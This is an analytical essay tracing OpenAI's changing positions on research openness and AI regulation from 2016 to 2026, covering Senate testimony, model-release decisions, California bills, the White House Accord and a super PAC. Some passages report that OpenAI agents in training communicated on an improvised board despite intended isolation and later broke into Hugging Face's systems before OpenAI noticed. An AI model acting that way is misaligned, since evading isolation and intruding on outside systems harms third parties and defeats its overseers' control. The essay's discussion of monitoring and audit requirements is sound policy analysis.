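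Brockman also made an exception for products, writing that companies published their basic research "but not the details of their products". This works while research and products are separate, as they were when DeepMind published its Atari methods and kept its data center work private. With a large language model, researchers train the same system that the company sells, so the exception can cover almost everything. Brockman himself wrote that a basic advance could lead to new products within months.

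At the hearing, Brockman argued more strongly for openness. The Register reported that he told the senators, "The biggest risk is that we lose the openness we have," and added that openness made it possible to plan for the future.

In private, OpenAI's founders already expected to become less open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the dangers of open-sourcing AI. He wrote that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the best strategy for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 in response to an earlier version of Musk's lawsuit.

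Ten months after receiving that email, Brockman made the recruitment argument to the Senate without mentioning that OpenAI might have reason to share less later. He was describing the field as it then was, and he never promised that OpenAI would publish everything forever. But senators deciding how to track AI would have wanted to know that one of the most open laboratories expected to share less as the technology became more powerful. OpenAI made this public in the Charter, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. At the 2018 House hearing, Brockman's recommendations no longer included open research.

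### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, with a language model called GPT-2. It published a paper but released only a small version of the model, because it feared people would use the full version to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

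Some researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and made its work harder to check. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model and estimated that making it would cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that withholding a model offers little protection if others can rebuild it so cheaply. The lack of misuse is more likely a sign that GPT-2 was not very dangerous than that the delay worked, since a copy was available for months before OpenAI's release.

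In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training in detail but sold access to the model instead of releasing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details too, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". Its report gave test results but not the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it, or how OpenAI had assembled the data and trained on it.

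Competition was a new reason for secrecy, since OpenAI had mentioned only safety and security in the Charter. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then more pressing than safety, though he expected safety to become more important. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "we were wrong". Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, replied that people cannot judge a model's biases or know where it is safe to use unless they can see what data it learned from. His objection is strongest where competition is the reason, because secrecy about data protects OpenAI from rivals more clearly than it protects the public from misuse.

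OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had said in January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on the subject. OpenAI now argued that people should be able to build on open models made in the United States, which was close to Brockman's national argument in 2016. To test for misuse, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. The decision to release depended heavily on those tests, because no developer can recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI did not release the training data, and it kept the weights of its most capable models private.

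OpenAI's promises in 2026 are more about disclosure than open science. *Our principles* commits the company to being transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. Government could learn a good deal from the measurements and outside assessments in OpenAI's June policy plan, but other scientists would not get the methods they need to reproduce the work.

### Why secrecy makes tracking harder

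In 2016, academics and commercial laboratories did most basic AI research, and the laboratories regularly published their findings. The White House's NSTC Committee on Technology had already warned that progress might be harder to monitor if competition led the laboratories to stop publishing.

The methods the committee suggested depend on what laboratories disclose. Officials who count papers and patents see only what laboratories choose to publish, and surveyed experts outside the leading companies rely on the same papers. OpenAI's own 2018 analysis of computing power worked best when a paper described the training in enough detail to count the arithmetic operations. The GPT-4 report did not include enough detail for that calculation, so outsiders had to estimate the figure from indirect evidence, even though anyone tracking the field would especially want to include GPT-4.

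Open weights let a government test a model without asking the developer's permission, and they let the public check the results. But a government that tested only gpt-oss would underestimate what OpenAI could do, because the company had stronger models. Private testing agreements can give officials, though not the public, some of the missing information.

Published research is even less useful for tracking what happens inside a company before a release. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing began exchanging messages on an improvised board, though the company had meant to isolate them from one another. In July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Officials who relied on OpenAI's papers would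 have had no warning. Even with full access to what OpenAI knew, they would not have known who was behind the attack while it was under way. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August, consistent with its promise in the Charter to share more safety research while publishing less of everything else.

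## From voluntary coordination to binding rules

A government can rely on companies to voluntarily report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or it can require them to. In 2016 Brockman proposed only voluntary reporting, as part of early coordination on safety. OpenAI later asked for much stronger government powers, then for weaker ones, and in 2026 for stronger ones again.

These positions are easier to compare if we separate four roles a government can take. The mildest is convening, where officials bring companies together to share information and agree on good practices, which any company can ignore. In voluntary testing, a government body such as CAISI evaluates the models that developers choose to submit. Mandatory disclosure or audit requires developers to report on their models, as President Biden's 2023 order did for some test results, or to let an outsider check them, but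 developers still decide what to release. The fourth role is approval, where developers need the government's permission before they release a model.

In 2016, Brockman proposed bringing people together to discuss AI. The largest step between that kind of voluntary coordination and binding rules is probably the one from audits to licensing, because a licensing agency can stop a company rather than just embarrass it.

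### From licensing to relief from state laws

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for something close to government approval of AI models before release. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it "vital" that companies working on the most powerful models test them internally and externally before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also wanted a broad range of experts to keep the safety standards up to date, and governments to work out how to license AI globally.

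Altman did not choose between licensing and registration or say where the threshold should be. The choice matters because a government can refuse a license, whereas with registration it may only learn that a model exists. Axios later recalled the stronger version, in which he asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits.

The first serious American bill on frontier models came from California the next year, and OpenAI opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them if their models caused catastrophic harm. Developers would not have needed a license, so on the main point the bill was less strict than what Altman had suggested.

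Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one, and that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Kwon's argument was compatible with Altman's testimony, since a company can want strict federal rules and no state ones. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so in practice OpenAI's position left developers without strict federal rules or state ones.

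In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration a 15-page set of proposals, answering a request for comment from OSTP, the office whose report Brockman had endorsed in 2016. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI suggested that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the US AI Safety Institute should get liability protections, "including preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Preemption means federal law overrides state law. Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the incentive for companies should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He thought the state process would be much worse than federal review.

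This proposal rewarded companies for voluntary testing. Lehane's point about quality is fair, because a federal institute can hire specialists and use classified information that a state cannot. But a state that loses a binding rule can no longer enforce it, and companies can leave a voluntary program. The proposal also came with requests for lighter treatment elsewhere, including freedom to train on copyrighted material and access to government data.

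### The May 2025 hearing and the letter to California

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the full Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, who had chaired the subcommittee that heard Brockman, now chaired the committee. He still worried about losing the lead to China, but he had become much more hostile to regulation. In the committee's record of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he attacked even official guidance documents, which he thought implied that engineers were not clever enough to build AI responsibly "without the bureaucrats". He added that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, said in his opening remarks that he was "very inspired" by what Cruz had said, and set aside his script to talk about growing up with the American internet.

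Altman then rejected several proposals for regulation. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he called requiring developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. When a senator asked about the milder idea of having NIST set AI standards, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

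His answer on NIST is less of a reversal than it sounds, because OpenAI had proposed in 2018 that NIST measure AI, which an agency can do without setting standards. His answer on vetting is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. In 2023 he wanted the government to use licensing or registration to ensure that companies tested powerful models before release. By 2025 he treated such a requirement as a threat to the industry, and the only role he clearly left open to government was a voluntary one.

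OpenAI applied the same thinking to California that summer, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a new frontier safety bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated August 11, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already worked with CAISI.

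The two routes that Lehane treated as equivalent involved different requirements for companies. According to Lehane, the European code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. The agreement with CAISI covered tests of capabilities related to national security, and Californians could not learn from those tests whether a company had a decent safety plan or reported its accidents. Under the proposal, a developer could have satisfied the whole state law through the CAISI agreement alone.

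OpenAI (2025) gave its reasons in a summary the next day. It said that about 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures, and that a "patchwork" of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. It expected that Chinese companies would probably ignore these laws and gain from the burden on their competitors. OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers, who could not absorb the costs as easily. It still described itself as "a nonprofit", as Brockman had in 2016, though it restructured two months later.

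### Binding rules in 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 plan called for compulsory testing but no power to block a release. OpenAI also became more supportive of state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they form a national standard that Congress can adopt. He named three elements for states to copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had started with disclosure, New York had followed, and Illinois had added outside verification.

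States would go no further, however. Lehane warned them against "policy creep" and wanted national security risks and highly technical reviews left to federal experts. OpenAI still wanted a single national standard, as it had when it opposed SB 1047. In 2025 it offered voluntary federal testing as a substitute for state law, but in 2026 it accepted mandatory state disclosure and audits until a federal law passed.

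On September 9 it went further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. The national framework he wanted would include:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity protections
- clear rules for reporting incidents
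- greater national preparedness
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement

Lehane also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that violates human intent or set boundaries, and to show that their safeguards work. If a model broke into another organization's protected systems during development or testing, its developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. That duty would have done little for Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. The monitoring requirement matters more, because a developer has to detect a break-in before it can report it.

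These requirements belong under mandatory disclosure and audit, with compulsory testing added. They would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and Lehane did not want them used to restrict open-weight models. He came closer to an approval requirement when he wrote that governments should set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. He didn't say whether a government could order a company to stop, or what would happen if the two disagreed about whether the company had met the threshold.

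In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Newsom. One would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The other two would cover children's use of companion chatbots and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities".

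A few days later Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, including independent audits of the largest AI companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had proposed such assessments in June, but its support for a bill requiring them was new.

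Congress had not passed any of this by early December. On December 4, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, a power OpenAI had left out of its June plan, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Altman had suggested in 2023.

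State rules are further along. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI president Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI had called voluntary commitments insufficient less than three weeks earlier. Brockman signed at the White House alongside President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Musk, who heads xAI, had lost his lawsuit against Brockman and Altman four months before the signing.

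*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

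The accord created no legal duties, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised audits, but the government's role was still to convene, as Brockman had proposed in 2016. Signing was consistent with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, since Lehane had said that industry standards should complement them, but it gave the administration an argument that new laws were unnecessary.

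The government has since put some pressure on the companies. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's new AI task force had told them to report incidents. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

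As of December 6, the pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December date by signing a contract before anyone had examined a model. OpenAI's safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, arguably already counts as the board committee.

### Brockman and Leading the Future

Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). In *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in October that the group opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It was spending millions on at least 48 House and Senate races.

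AI safety advocates told Reuters that the gift raised doubts about whether OpenAI's executives really want binding rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, said some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know where public opinion is, and accused them of creating a super PAC with the "sole purpose" of opposing pro-regulation candidates. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted members of Congress who would advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

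The group's spending helps clarify that aim, which sounds like OpenAI's. It backed Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports blocking states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. It also sent money to two Republican candidates, in Louisiana and Washington state, who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. An affiliated non-profit ran advertisements for a national standard in place of state rules. These positions are closer to OpenAI's position in 2025 than to its position in September 2026, when it was endorsing state laws until Congress acted.

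OpenAI replied in a blog post that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. That reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI funds the group, but it doesn't do much to explain what Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, himself wants. His spokesperson declined to comment on the donations. In a 2025 post on X, Brockman wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and that it means being thoughtful. He could hold that view and still fund Leading the Future if he thinks most of the proposed rules are bad. But the group is more reliable at helping candidates who oppose rules than at helping anyone write good ones.

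The *New York Times* reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, according to Rozen. Leading the Future declined to comment. If the report is right, Brockman may have changed his mind at about the time OpenAI changed its policy, or he may have wanted to avoid more criticism. The amount is little help in deciding which, because it is less than a tenth of one percent of his stake in OpenAI.

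### Changed circumstances or changed interests

OpenAI says its 2026 position reflects changes in AI, and there are good reasons to accept this explanation. In 2016 there was no general-purpose product to license, and few people who answered the White House's request for comment wanted broad regulation. By September 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and Lehane reported that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. A company that sees those events as a warning should want stronger rules than before.

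This explanation fits 2025 poorly, because Altman asked for less regulation at his second Senate appearance than at his first, even though models had become more capable. A defender of OpenAI could point to other real changes, such as stronger Chinese competition and the number of state bills. Lehane gave a more political account at the time, telling Axios that "our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going" and that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they deployed AI. The incidents of 2026 make that comfort look premature. Basu also noted a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, which suggests that some of the relevant evidence was available before the policy changed.

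The other reading is that OpenAI's positions follow its interests. In 2016 it had no products for a regulator to delay. By September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Rozen pointed out that federal requirements could reduce profits if they slowed releases. OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025 fits this reading, since the company had more and more to lose. Its preference for one national standard, which lasted through every change of position after 2023, fits too, because a single standard would save OpenAI from dealing with many legislatures.

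But OpenAI asked for binding rules in 2026, when it had the most at stake and the president was praising self-policing, which is hard to explain by money alone. Its proposals also don't look much like an attempt to burden smaller rivals, since they would exempt small developers. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the delay costs less if private investors are willing to supply the money. Blaettler would answer that supporting regulation is now good public relations and requires little of OpenAI as long as Congress doesn't pass anything.

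Interests and politics seem to explain the retreat of 2025 better than changed circumstances do, though changed circumstances explain at least part of the return to binding rules in 2026. Companies' positions on the bills now in Congress could help show whether this is right. A company that mainly wants to look responsible can support audits and incident reports without giving up much, but would find it much harder to support a law that lets the government block its next model and leaves stricter state laws in place.
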